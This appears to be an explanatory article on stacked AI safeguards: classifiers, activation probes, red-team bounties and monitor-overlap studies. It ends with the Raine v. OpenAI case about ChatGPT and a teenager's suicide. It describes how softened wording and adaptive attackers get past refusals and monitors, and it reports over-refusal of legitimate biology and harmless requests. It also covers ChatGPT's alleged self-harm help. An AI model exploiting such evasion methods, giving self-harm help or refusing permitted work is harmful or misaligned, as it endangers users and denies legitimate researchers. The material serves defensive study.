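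The first version used two classifiers, one of which read the question. The other scored the answer after every token (a word or piece of a word), estimating whether the complete answer would be harmful. When the score crossed a threshold, the software stopped the answer. This safeguard depends on the surrounding software as well as the classifier. During testing, a software error let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

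To test the filters, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a guarded model and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. The team chose this target because a novice needs detailed help with many steps and can't tell when an answer is wrong. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the attacks (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. When the graders required roughly the full detail, the best result was six out of ten, which didn't meet the team's definition of a universal jailbreak but still yielded a good deal of harmful information.

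The filter that withstood this testing refused far too many harmless requests for everyday use. The overhead figures the team published are for a later version, which they built from a smaller model and trained on chemical weapons. It added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on ordinary Claude traffic and 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. In automated tests, the later version refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, against 14% without classifiers. In 2025 Anthropic had not yet shown that a single filter could both withstand thousands of hours of testing and run with low overhead.

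### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, came closer. The old answer classifier read the answer without the question, and further testing found attacks that exploited this. Their "exchange classifier" reads the two together, but uses about 50% more computing than the old pair of classifiers. To reduce this, they first added a classifier that needs less computing to pick out suspicious exchanges, then replaced it with an activation probe. They count a jailbreak as high-risk if it gets answers to more than five of eight test questions at half the detail of an unguarded model.

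| Design | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate question and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Activation probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

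The final design uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier. Its refusal rate of 0.05% was measured over a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the filter ran alongside the live product without blocking anyone.

The gain in protection is less certain. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design and found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours to discover, and no universal one. At the old pair's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks, with a 12% chance of one or none. That 12% assumes discoveries are independent, which they aren't, because testers build on what has already worked. The test questions and rewards also changed over time. The new design is probably at least as strong as the old one, but a single jailbreak is weak evidence for ranking it above the other two.

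Prize money may also attract the wrong testers. Participants in the reward programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-classifier cascade, but experts working outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

A successful jailbreak can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one kind of attack and to 32.3% under another. A novice who gets past the filter may therefore receive bad instructions and not know it. The gap between the two attacks suggests that a better attack could reduce accuracy less, so this effect is not a reliable safeguard.

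### A probe as the first check

A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training and adds up the results. It estimates how likely an exchange is to be harmful as σ(*w* · *a* + *b*), where *a* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Anthropic's probe reads activations from every layer of the model and smooths its score across neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger it.

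The probe needs little extra computation because it uses activations the model has already computed to write its answer. For one mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe adds about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

On Anthropic's traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, where the final score combined the probe's result with that of a separate classifier in nearly equal parts. Out of a million exchanges, about 55,000 would be checked more closely and 500 refused. A false alarm from the probe mostly just uses some extra computing, so Anthropic can set its threshold low. A miss is more serious because the second classifier never receives the exchange, so the recall of the whole system can't be higher than the probe's.

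When Anthropic compared scores on jailbreak attempts, the scores from the probe and the separate classifier agreed less than those from two separate classifiers. The probe and classifier together let through fewer attacks than either alone.

Google also uses probes in its public Gemini products, but its published evidence concerns cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested the probes on users' input but not on the model's answers. Very long prompts were the main difficulty. A basic probe that averaged its score over the whole text missed 99% of the attacks in them, while a probe that took the highest score from any short stretch missed 3%. The second probe also didn't need long prompts in its training data, which avoided a 22-fold increase in training cost.

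Google's best arrangement used the probe's result when its score was very high or very low and sent the uncertain cases, around 8% of the total, to a full language model. It made slightly fewer errors than the language model alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. The selected probe still missed 42% of prompts that another AI had written to disguise an attack. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence. The results support using probes to save money but don't show how well a probe would catch a dangerous biology request.

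### Who gets the false alarms

A refusal rate of 0.05% is negligible for most customers, but it is an average that includes everyone who uses Claude to write code or answer e-mail. Those people rarely ask about the topics a biology filter covers, while biologists do so every working day. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifier did, even after they set both to the same refusal rate on general conversations.

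*Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a researcher giving six models a question about a laboratory method used in diagnosing infections. Claude Opus 5.5 refused it on biosecurity grounds. Opus 5 and the four open-weight models all answered, and a molecular biologist scored the best open model's answer at 85% and Opus 5's at 75%. One question with one grader can't measure how often Opus 5.5 refuses. In this case, though, the filter sent a legitimate researcher to models with no such filter, a drawback that an average would not show.

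The prompts a model answers can also change after release. SecureBio now regularly reruns BioTIER, its set of 542 biology prompts, and most models' results stayed flat between early October and early November 2026. But SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to 57%. A researcher who relied on a system card published at launch would get the wrong idea of what that model does now.

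Off-the-shelf, general-purpose filters don't reliably separate biological threats from legitimate research. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* tested publicly available classifiers on biology. Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught 76% of threats but refused 55% of legitimate research. Nemotron accepted 88% of routine work but caught only 9% of threats. Changing the threshold mostly reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, and a third classifier, Shieldstral, did badly at every setting. Anthropic's written list of permitted content addresses this problem more directly by giving the classifier examples of work it should allow.

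### Why trusted access makes refusals matter again

Filters obstruct verified biologists more than other customers, yet these are the customers a provider has most reason to believe. The obvious remedy is to loosen the filters for them. The model's own refusals may then be the last safeguard that can stop an answer, even if they made no difference on the public product. SecureBio gives this as a reason to keep refusals in the model, along with the risk that a jailbreak gets past the classifiers. If OpenAI had given trusted customers the early GPT-6.2 Astra with its biology classifiers off, the model would have refused about one in fifty requests of the kind SecureBio tested. Only account-level safeguards, such as vetting and monitoring, would have remained for the rest.

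OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind, a series of models for life-sciences research, is the main example of trusted access in biology. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a model trained further from GPT-5.5 and offered to qualified scientists, research institutes and government partners. Outside biology, it received the same model-level safety training as GPT-5.5. OpenAI later widened access, announcing in *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* on 11 September 2026 that eligible organisations worldwide could apply. In October, *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* set out a plan for university laboratories.

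The newest model in the series is GPT-Rosalind-6. The safeguards chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum*, published on 30 October 2026, treats "Trust-based access" separately from "Model behavior and system safeguards". The separation is useful because OpenAI vets organisations, whereas the model's refusals apply to anyone using it. An approved application is evidence about the organisation, but much weaker evidence about what one employee will type next year, or about someone who has stolen that employee's password.

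Refusals strict enough for the public would make a biology model useless to biologists. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two levels of access, Research and Discovery, each with its own models and biological safeguards. Trained refusals can also vary by account. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk.

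SecureBio's BioTIER prompts separate a narrow set of catastrophic topics from risky research and ordinary biology. SecureBio thinks the catastrophic topics should be restricted, the risky research should be open to verified scientists, and ordinary biology should be open to everyone. A provider could follow this division by training the model to refuse the catastrophic topics for every customer and leaving the risky research to filters that it can relax after vetting. To check this arrangement, an evaluator would have to test the trusted version with its filters relaxed, because the public version could get a perfect score even if only its filters were blocking the catastrophic topics.

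## Whether stacked safeguards catch different requests

A provider that combines refusal training with a classifier hopes that each will catch what the other misses. With the classifiers off, SecureBio measured how often GPT-6.2 Astra itself refused. But even with exact miss rates for both layers, a provider wouldn't know how often they miss the same request.

Engineers call the use of several protections defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that its success depends on how much the layers' failures overlap, and that layers failing under exactly the same conditions protect no better than a single layer.

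Suppose one layer misses a share *p* of harmful requests and another misses a share *q*. The correlation between their misses, φ (phi), is 0 if they miss independently and 1 if they miss exactly the same requests. The share that gets past both is:

joint miss rate = *pq* + φ√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

If two layers each miss 10% of requests and their misses are independent, 1% of requests get past both. If the misses are correlated with φ = 0.5, 5.5% get past both (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09). The second layer then stops only 45% of what the first lets through, instead of 90%.

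A low φ can be misleading when the miss rates differ. If one layer misses 10% and the other 50%, φ can't exceed one third, even when the weaker layer misses everything the stronger one misses.

Layers can also fail on the same requests even if they work differently. Suppose 80% of harmful requests are easy to recognise and neither layer misses them, while each layer independently misses a random half of the remaining 20%. Each layer then misses 10% of all harmful requests, but both miss 5%, rather than the 1% expected if their misses were unrelated, because all the misses fall among the same hard requests.

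### Measuring a filter on what the model would answer

Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests, and a classifier flags the same 90. The classifier has a recall of 90%, but removing it would not change which of these requests get answered. To find out what it adds, a tester has to measure its recall on the ten requests that the model would answer.

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, did this with 647 harmful requests from three public test collections. A language model rewrote them so that each existed in three versions with the same aim. One only implied the aim, one stated it plainly and one stated it bluntly. That model and a second one checked that the aim stayed the same. Two people reviewed a sample of 100 and found that it had in 97% and 100% of cases. But they often ranked the plain version as more explicit than the blunt one,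 so the contrast between the implied version and the other two is more reliable than the contrast between plain and blunt.

Karne sent each version to Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open-weight model from Google, eight times and counted a version as answered if Gemma complied at least once. Gemma answered 340 of the 647 requests when the aim was implied, 71 when it was plain and 12 when it was blunt. Gemma refused 344 requests in the blunt version but answered them in a softer one.

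Karne had the answers graded against the original request to check whether the softer request was also milder and deserved an answer. Two automated graders both found at least one harmful answer for 297 of the 344 requests, and human reviewers rated nearly all the answers in their sample as harmful.

Karne then tested seven monitors, setting each to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless chat messages. Four are classifiers that read only the text of the request. Two are activation probes on Gemma, and the last, Latent Guard, compares Gemma's activations on a request with its activations on known harmful and harmless ones. The recall figures below are for the versions that only implied the aim.

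| Monitor | What it reads | Recall on requests Gemma refused | Recall on requests Gemma answered | Let through, of the 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Text | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| WildGuard | Text | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| Qwen3Guard | Text | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Attention probe | Activations | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | Activations | 66% | 24% | 261 |
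| Linear probe | Activations | 67% | 21% | 270 |

An ordinary test with blunt requests would have missed much of this. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the blunt requests, but Gemma refused nearly all of them anyway.

Gemma's refusals and a monitor are two layers, so the formula applies to them. On the implied versions, φ is about 0.49 for Gemma and the attention probe. Together they missed 41% of the requests, compared with the 29% expected if their misses were independent. For Gemma and gpt-oss-safeguard, φ is only about 0.08, though gpt-oss-safeguard's recall on plainly worded requests was twice as high for those Gemma refused as for those Gemma answered. Its verdicts also varied so much between runs that Karne took a majority vote of three.

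Karne found that the activations associated with harm were much weaker for requests that Gemma answered than for those it refused. This explains the probes' poor results, because a probe that depends on the same signal as the refusal will tend to fail when the refusal does.

The text classifiers don't use Gemma's activations, but at least one reacts to wording in a similar way. Karne altered Qwen3Guard's activations to resemble those for blunt wording, without changing the text of the requests. Qwen3Guard then flagged 100% of the answered requests, up from 26%. When Karne derived the change entirely from harmless requests, it flagged 96%. This suggests that Qwen3Guard treats bluntness as a sign of harm, although Karne ran the experiment on only one classifier.

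A second model, Qwen3-32B, answered even more requests, 482 when the aim was implied and 27 when it was stated bluntly. The best classifier let through 195 of the 470 requests that this model answered only when they were worded more softly.

### Stacking with a fixed allowance of false alarms

If either of two monitors can flag a request and their thresholds stay the same, together they catch at least as many harmful requests as the better one does alone. They also raise more false alarms. If each flags 1% of harmless requests, together they can flag up to 2%.

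The best pair of monitors in Karne's study let through 108 of the 344 requests, compared with 153 for the best single monitor, but flagged 1.8% of the harmless messages. With its threshold loosened until it also flagged 1.8% of them, gpt-oss-safeguard alone let through 116. Adding the second monitor therefore stopped only eight more requests than loosening the threshold did.

Karne also tightened the thresholds until each pair flagged no more than 1% of harmless messages. At that limit, no pair in which either monitor could raise a flag did better than gpt-oss-safeguard alone. Averaging two monitors' scores helped for one of the 21 pairs, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, which let through 133 harmful messages. A stack of all seven monitors let through 184.

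Karne attributes the result to a blind spot that the monitors share, and 15 of the 21 pairs did miss the same requests more often than if their misses were independent. The excess was usually small, though. Under the 1% limit, the best pair without averaging let through 163 requests. If its members' misses had been unrelated, it would have let through about 149, barely fewer than the 153 for one monitor. Most of the disappointing result therefore comes from the stricter thresholds that the monitors need in order to share the 1% allowance.

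A provider can catch much more by accepting more false alarms. When WildGuard flagged 10% of harmless messages, it let through only 39 of the 344 requests. A 10% false-alarm rate would be far too high if the filter refused every flagged message outright, but it could suit the first stage of a two-stage filter.

The allowance also depends on the harmless messages used to set it. When Karne used a different collection of chats, the number WildGuard let through at the 1% setting rose from 177 to 258. A provider's own traffic could change the figures too.

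### Teaching a classifier to ignore wording

Retraining helped far more than stacking. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the other 197. Before retraining, it caught 24% of the test requests that Gemma answered in the implied version. Retraining on the original wording alone raised this to 42%, and retraining on all three versions raised it to 98%.

Qwen3Guard reached 98% but now also flagged 16% of harmless requests that used indirect wording, because every indirect request in its training data had been harmful. Karne added harmless requests in the same three styles, which cut these false alarms to 1.1% and left recall at 89%.

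The retrained classifier still wrongly flagged some harmless text containing alarming words. On a set of 250 harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), retraining raised its false-positive rate from 0.4% to 9.4%. Adding more harmless examples with such words, and a penalty for changing the scores of harmless text, lowered the rate to 4.8% with almost the same recall. The side effect was worse for Llama Guard 3, as the training that raised its recall from 5% to 91% also made it flag 30% of the harmless questions.

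Karne added 1,350 more harmless but dangerous-looking requests to the training set that used only the original wording, and the classifier's recall fell to 4%. These requests were often indirect, so the classifier learned to treat indirect wording as safe.

### Seven defences around one model

Karne's requests were fixed in advance, whereas a determined attacker changes tactics after each failure. In *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble*, Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues (2026) used an automated attacker that adapted to the defence it faced. The attacker tried to get models to comply with 100 harmful requests, and its main target was Vicuna-7B, a small and fairly old open-weight model.

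The study tested seven defences: two filters based on text statistics, two activation probes, a safety classifier, an instruction that encourages the model to refuse, and a method that makes several altered copies of a prompt and follows the majority response. It measured the overlap between them in three ways.

For the first measure, they attacked each defence separately and checked whether the attacker succeeded on the same harmful requests. Among the 15 pairs of defences that didn't include the safety classifier, φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Two runs of the same attack with no defence had an average φ of 0.62, so the attack alone could produce about this much overlap, without a serious weakness shared by the defences. Differences in how easily the attack got each kind of answer from Vicuna accounted for 71% of the overlap.

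An earlier version of the paper reported φ between 0.30 and 0.75 as evidence that the defences don't fail independently. The revised version corrects a flaw that could make attacks on different defences repeat the same search, and adds the comparison with undefended runs. It still finds that the failures aren't independent, but no longer supports attributing this to particular combinations of methods.

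For the second measure, every defence received the same 800 attack prompts. One text filter and one probe had a φ of exactly 1, because neither blocked any prompts. The safety classifier blocked 786. On another model, Llama-2-7b-chat, a probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts but barely changed which attacks succeeded, because nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. This is the problem Karne found with ordinary recall, in a test with an active attacker.

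For the third measure, Alotaibi and colleagues attacked the full stack of defences and compared the result with a prediction based on tests of each defence alone. The prediction assumes that a harmful request succeeds against the stack only if it succeeded against every defence alone, and that the stack refuses a harmless request if any single defence refused it.

| Result on Vicuna-7B | Single defences | Predicted for the stack | Measured for the stack |
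|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, all seven defences | 3% to 75% | 2% | 2% |
| Successful attacks, without the safety classifier | 65% to 75% | 47% | 57% |
| Harmless requests refused, all seven defences | 8% to 39% | 60% | 83% |
| Harmless requests refused, without the safety classifier | 8% to 39% | 56% | 82% |

The safety classifier accounted for nearly all of the full stack's effect. Without it, the other six safeguards together did somewhat better than the best of them alone, but the improvement was less than half of what was predicted. None of the four pairs that the team assembled did better than its stronger member alone. Testing safeguards separately is a poor way to predict how well a stack will perform, partly because a real attacker can adapt to the whole stack.

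The stack also refused 23 harmless requests that no single defence had refused. Two of the defences change the model's input, which affects both its answer and the activations that the probes use. On a second set of 400 harmless but sensitive-looking requests, the full stack refused 398.

Even the safety classifier's good result depended on the attacker. It let through 3% of attacks from the first automated attacker and 19% from a second, although the second made about a thirtieth as many attempts. A provider that tested only against the first would have greatly overestimated the classifier's protection.

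### Rules and model judges for agents' actions

An agent can delete a database in a single step, so developers often check each action before the agent carries it out. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, compared a set of 174 rules that match patterns in an action's text with four chat models acting as judges. The test used 1,119 labelled actions, including 560 that should be blocked.

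Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions they should have blocked. Both missed the same 5.2% of actions, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent, a correlation (φ) of about 0.43. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but the rules and one of these judges both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected under independence.

Using judges from different companies didn't make them independent. A model from DeepSeek had a φ between 0.27 and 0.44 with the other four judges. Some actions are harder to judge than others, and Yang attributes between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess overlap to this, depending on the calculation method. The data don't show what causes the rest.

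Yang also measured what a new layer added to each possible group of three judges. Across the four groups, the rules caught 86 dangerous actions that the judges had let through, while a fourth judge caught 22. An action could count more than once if several groups missed it. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rules' own miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that the groups of judges had missed.

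These totals count a request for human review as a miss. If it counts as a catch, the rules' advantage shrinks to 31 against 21. One judge asked for review of 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, so its miss rate is 1.4% if those requests count as catches and 9.8% if they count as misses. The lower figure is fair only if someone is available to review the action before it goes ahead.

Rules can be independent of the judges and still be weak. On a group of actions involving cloud services and software deployment, Yang's rules missed 52.9% of what they should have blocked, so they would let through about half of whatever a judge missed. On dangerous commands collected by another team, the rules missed 431 of 558, and their misses overlapped more with those of the judges.

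The main test favours the rules in one respect, because the team that developed them also wrote the test actions and had used 300 of those actions to tune the rules. Yang found no correlation between the rules and the judges, but the sample was too small to establish that none exists. No one tried to get around the checks, so the low joint miss rate might not hold against someone who knows the rules. Still, for catching an agent's accidental mistakes, adding a different kind of check seems better than adding another model.

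### Whether refusing more makes a model safer

The false alarms of stacked layers add up. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured over-refusal, the share of harmless requests a model declines, and harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests to which it gives an unsafe answer. Across 21 open-weight models, they found almost no correlation between the two (−0.032). A provider might accept more false alarms in the belief that a model that refuses more is safer, but this result does not support that belief.

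Airavata, a model from India, refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of harmless requests and gave unsafe answers to 0.16% of harmful ones. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.26% of harmless requests but complied with 29.71% of harmful ones.

The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because harmful compliance is hard to measure. Al Hasan and Biswas had two language models grade the answers. The two graders' figures had a correlation of 0.990 for over-refusal but only 0.356 for harmful compliance. They disagreed most about partial help and answers with warnings. Random measurement errors tend to hide real correlations, so Al Hasan and Biswas could have missed a modest relationship between the two failures.

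The audit compares different models, so it doesn't show that a provider can make one classifier stricter without a downside. The examples do show that a high refusal rate doesn't prove a model is safe, and that one model can do well on both measures.

Over-refusal also affects some users more than others. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, about twice its average of 8.61% on the same test. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish.

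### Production filters, answers and account history

None of these studies tested the full set of safeguards around a commercial product. Karne ran Gemma without a system prompt and with its reasoning mode off. Karne also dropped 29 requests that the rewriting model declined to handle, most of them about biology, so the results provide little evidence about the specialised biology filters that Anthropic and OpenAI use. Alotaibi and colleagues tested two small models, and Yang's judges were general-purpose chat models given the study's own instructions.

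The lack of answer classifiers is a larger gap. All seven of Karne's monitors check the request before the model writes anything. A request may only imply its aim, but a useful answer has to contain the harmful information, which is how Karne's graders could recognise it. An answer classifier would therefore have more evidence, and the requests it misses might overlap less with those the model misses.

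Anthropic's work on its own filters gives some support to the idea that stacked safeguards catch different requests. Cunningham and colleagues found that some attacks that got past a check on the request became detectable once the model started to answer. Testers found four jailbreaks that worked on every test question against the older pair of classifiers, after an average of 27 hours. They found only one against the exchange classifier, which reads the request and answer together, and it took 100 hours. The numbers are small, and the testers put different amounts of effort into the two systems.

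Public filters show a smaller benefit. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared checking only the request with checking both the request and the answer. On one older model, adding the answer check raised the share of jailbreaks that Llama Guard 4 detected from 67.6% to 72%, and the share that OpenAI's moderation tool detected from 39.5% to 39.6%. On another model, Llama Guard 4 scored slightly lower with both checks than with the request check alone, which should be impossible when either check can raise a flag. Differences of a few tenths of a point are therefore meaningless in this test, but the results suggest that an answer check adds little if it uses a weak classifier.

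Account history could help even when each check is unreliable. The best of Karne's monitors let through 44% of the 344 requests. If a person sent five such requests and the misses were independent, all five would get through less than 2% of the time, and a single flag might lead a reviewer to look at the rest. However, one person's messages tend to be similar in subject and wording, so a classifier that misses the first is more likely to miss the others. None of these studies followed users across messages, so they can't show how much of that advantage would remain.

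## Self-harm: warning signs in a teenager's ChatGPT conversations

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, used ChatGPT for about seven months before he died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their case, Raine v. OpenAI, concerns how a provider's safeguards handled one person's messages over months, which none of the tests of stacked filters examined.

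Most of what the public knows about the conversations comes from the two sides in the lawsuit. Matthew and Maria Raine's *First Amended Complaint* quotes many of the messages, which the family found on Adam's devices. OpenAI objects in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted selectively. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal and later said the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

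### What the parents allege

Adam began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and was confiding in it by late autumn. He was using GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released that May. His parents allege that from January 2025 it gave him information about suicide methods. In March he uploaded photographs of injuries from an attempt, and the model recognised a medical emergency but continued the conversation. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT asked him not to. It later offered to help him write a note to his parents, and on the last night it answered practical questions about his preparations.

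The complaint gives two dates for the offer to help with the note, five days before his death and one day before. A human reviewer might have had time to act in five days but not in one. But if the rest of the account is right, the warning signs had started months earlier.

The parents also blame OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave. They say that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced a rule to refuse any discussion of self-harm with an instruction to let users "feel heard and understood" and never to "change or quit the conversation". They say it then removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content in February 2025. But elsewhere in the complaint they say the Model Spec required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests and provide crisis resources. On that reading, ChatGPT was allowed to keep talking about suicide but not to help with it, so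 the help it allegedly gave broke OpenAI's rules.

By his parents' count, Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April, and his messages about self-harm increased tenfold. His parents attribute these increases to the February change, but he was also becoming more unwell then, so the timing alone doesn't show the cause.

### The 377 flagged messages

The parents allege that OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image in real time and flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 with scores above 50% and 23 above 90%. The number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory feature, which carries details from one chat to another, had also recorded that Adam was 16.

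These scores estimate whether a message contains self-harm content, not how likely its writer is to die, so a plea for help could score as high as a plan. The classifier also missed the last photograph Adam sent, scoring it 0% although it showed his preparations.

The parents say that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation, although the company had the means to do so. As evidence, they point out that ChatGPT refuses to reproduce copyrighted books. But in that example ChatGPT declines one request and the user can go on typing, so it doesn't show that a classifier could end the conversation.

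It is unclear when the scores were produced. The parents describe them as OpenAI's own records, but they attribute the 0% to the Moderation API, which outside developers can run on their own material. The family had Adam's chats and could have scored them after his death. If so, the scores show what OpenAI's classifier could detect, but not that any person or system at OpenAI had received a warning by March 2025. OpenAI's internal logs could establish when the chats were scored.

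### OpenAI's answer and the state of the case

OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company called the death a tragedy and denied that ChatGPT had caused it. It said the chatbot had directed Adam more than 100 times to crisis resources and trusted people. It also said he had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts going back years and people who had ignored his cries for help.

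None of this contradicts the messages the parents quote, because a model can recommend a helpline 100 times and still give dangerous help in another reply. The figure is evidence that the trained response appeared often, but not that it was reliable or that it helped him.

OpenAI also argued that Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm, according to an account of the filing carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. OpenAI's terms prohibited asking for advice about self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the way the company had programmed it to act.

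The argument does little to show that OpenAI's safeguards worked, whatever its merit in court. The rule could protect Adam only if OpenAI could tell from the messages that he was breaking it, and in that case OpenAI had grounds to step in.

The court has not yet decided who was responsible. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', be coordinated (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). In August another judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead for the plaintiffs (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (1 December 2026) describes families still waiting to learn whether the law can hold the company responsible.

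### Why long conversations weaken the model's safeguards

OpenAI made its clearest admission outside court, in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published the day the Raines sued. It acknowledges that OpenAI's safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT correctly points to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions wanting to die, but after many messages gives an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI was describing a general weakness and did not say it had affected Adam.

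A model's weights stay the same throughout a conversation, so "degrade" doesn't mean that training wears off as a person types. The text the model receives does change, because it writes each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier answers. A model may have learned to respond safely to a short, plain statement of suicidal intent without learning to do so after hundreds of intimate messages. It can also continue a pattern set by its earlier replies. OpenAI doesn't explain the mechanism in detail, but this account fits its example.

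This is a model-level failure because behaviour trained into the weights no longer appears when it is needed. A classifier that scores each message separately would work as well on the thousandth message as on the first. Software around the model can still compensate, for instance by passing the conversation to another model.

Heavy use of a model is risky even if its replies don't become less safe as a conversation grows. If each reply independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being seriously harmful, 300 replies would include at least one seriously harmful reply about 26% of the time, and 3,000 replies about 95% of the time. The model would still look very safe on a test that asks one question and grades one answer. If its replies also became less safe during long conversations, the risk would be higher still.

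### Was there a detector with no action attached?

The table applies the four questions to each safeguard as it stood before Adam's death. OpenAI's description dates from August 2025, so it doesn't prove that every measure was running in the same form in April.

| Safeguard | Was it there? | Could it see danger? | Could it act in time? | Did it act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training to withhold instructions and point to help | Yes, since early 2023, according to OpenAI | Yes, Adam wrote openly about suicide | Yes, in every reply | Partly: OpenAI counts over 100 referrals, while the parents quote harmful replies |
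| Classifier that blocks unsafe answers | OpenAI described one in August 2025 | Yes, though OpenAI says it sometimes underrated severity | Yes | Not established |
| Scoring of messages and images | Alleged | Alleged: 377 flags, but 0% for the last photograph | Yes, if the scores date from the time | Allegedly, no conversation stopped |
| Human review | OpenAI described it for danger to others, not for self-harm | Only if software passed the case on | Probably, given months of messages | Allegedly not |
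| Alert to parents | No, OpenAI added it in September 2025 | No | No | No |
| Usage policy | Yes | No | Only through other safeguards | OpenAI cited it in court |

The parents in effect allege that OpenAI had a detector that triggered no action. The first two safeguards in the table, however, could act. The model could refuse or recommend help, and by OpenAI's count it recommended help many times. OpenAI's answer classifier could block a reply. If harmful answers still got through, the model or the classifier had failed to identify them as harmful, or the threshold for blocking was too high.

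The allegation fits the account level much better. By August 2025 OpenAI had trained reviewers for conversations about harming other people, but it described no equivalent for people at risk of harming themselves. It said it was not referring those cases to the police, to respect people's privacy. Privacy is a serious reason not to send police to someone's home, but a weaker reason not to have an employee read the conversation, since OpenAI's reviewers already read private chats about violence.

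Account history would also have helped with the classifier's mistakes. The last photograph scored 0%, so checking it alone would have found nothing. A safeguard that checked the whole account could still have used months of flagged messages, provided OpenAI really had the scores at the time.

Sending every such case to a person would be expensive. In a PolitiFact article, Tuquero (2025) reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people. Spending ten minutes on each would take reviewers 200,000 hours a week, or about 5,000 full-time employees. A classifier that also wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would add about 8 million people. OpenAI would need to prioritize, and an obvious case to review first would be a user it knew to be 16 whose flagged messages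 were increasing rapidly.

Automatic responses cost less, but people disagree about which would help. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a non-profit that works on children's online safety, told Tuquero that mentioning a hotline while continuing the conversation doesn't interrupt harmful engagement. Torney and Lizzie Irwin of the Center for Humane Technology want companies to stop chatbots from holding conversations about mental-health crises. That would have prevented the later exchanges the Raines describe, but it could also leave someone with no one else to talk to and only a hotline number. It might be better for the chatbot to stop acting as a confidant but keep talking with the person until someone else is there, which only works if the provider has a way to reach someone.

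### What OpenAI changed

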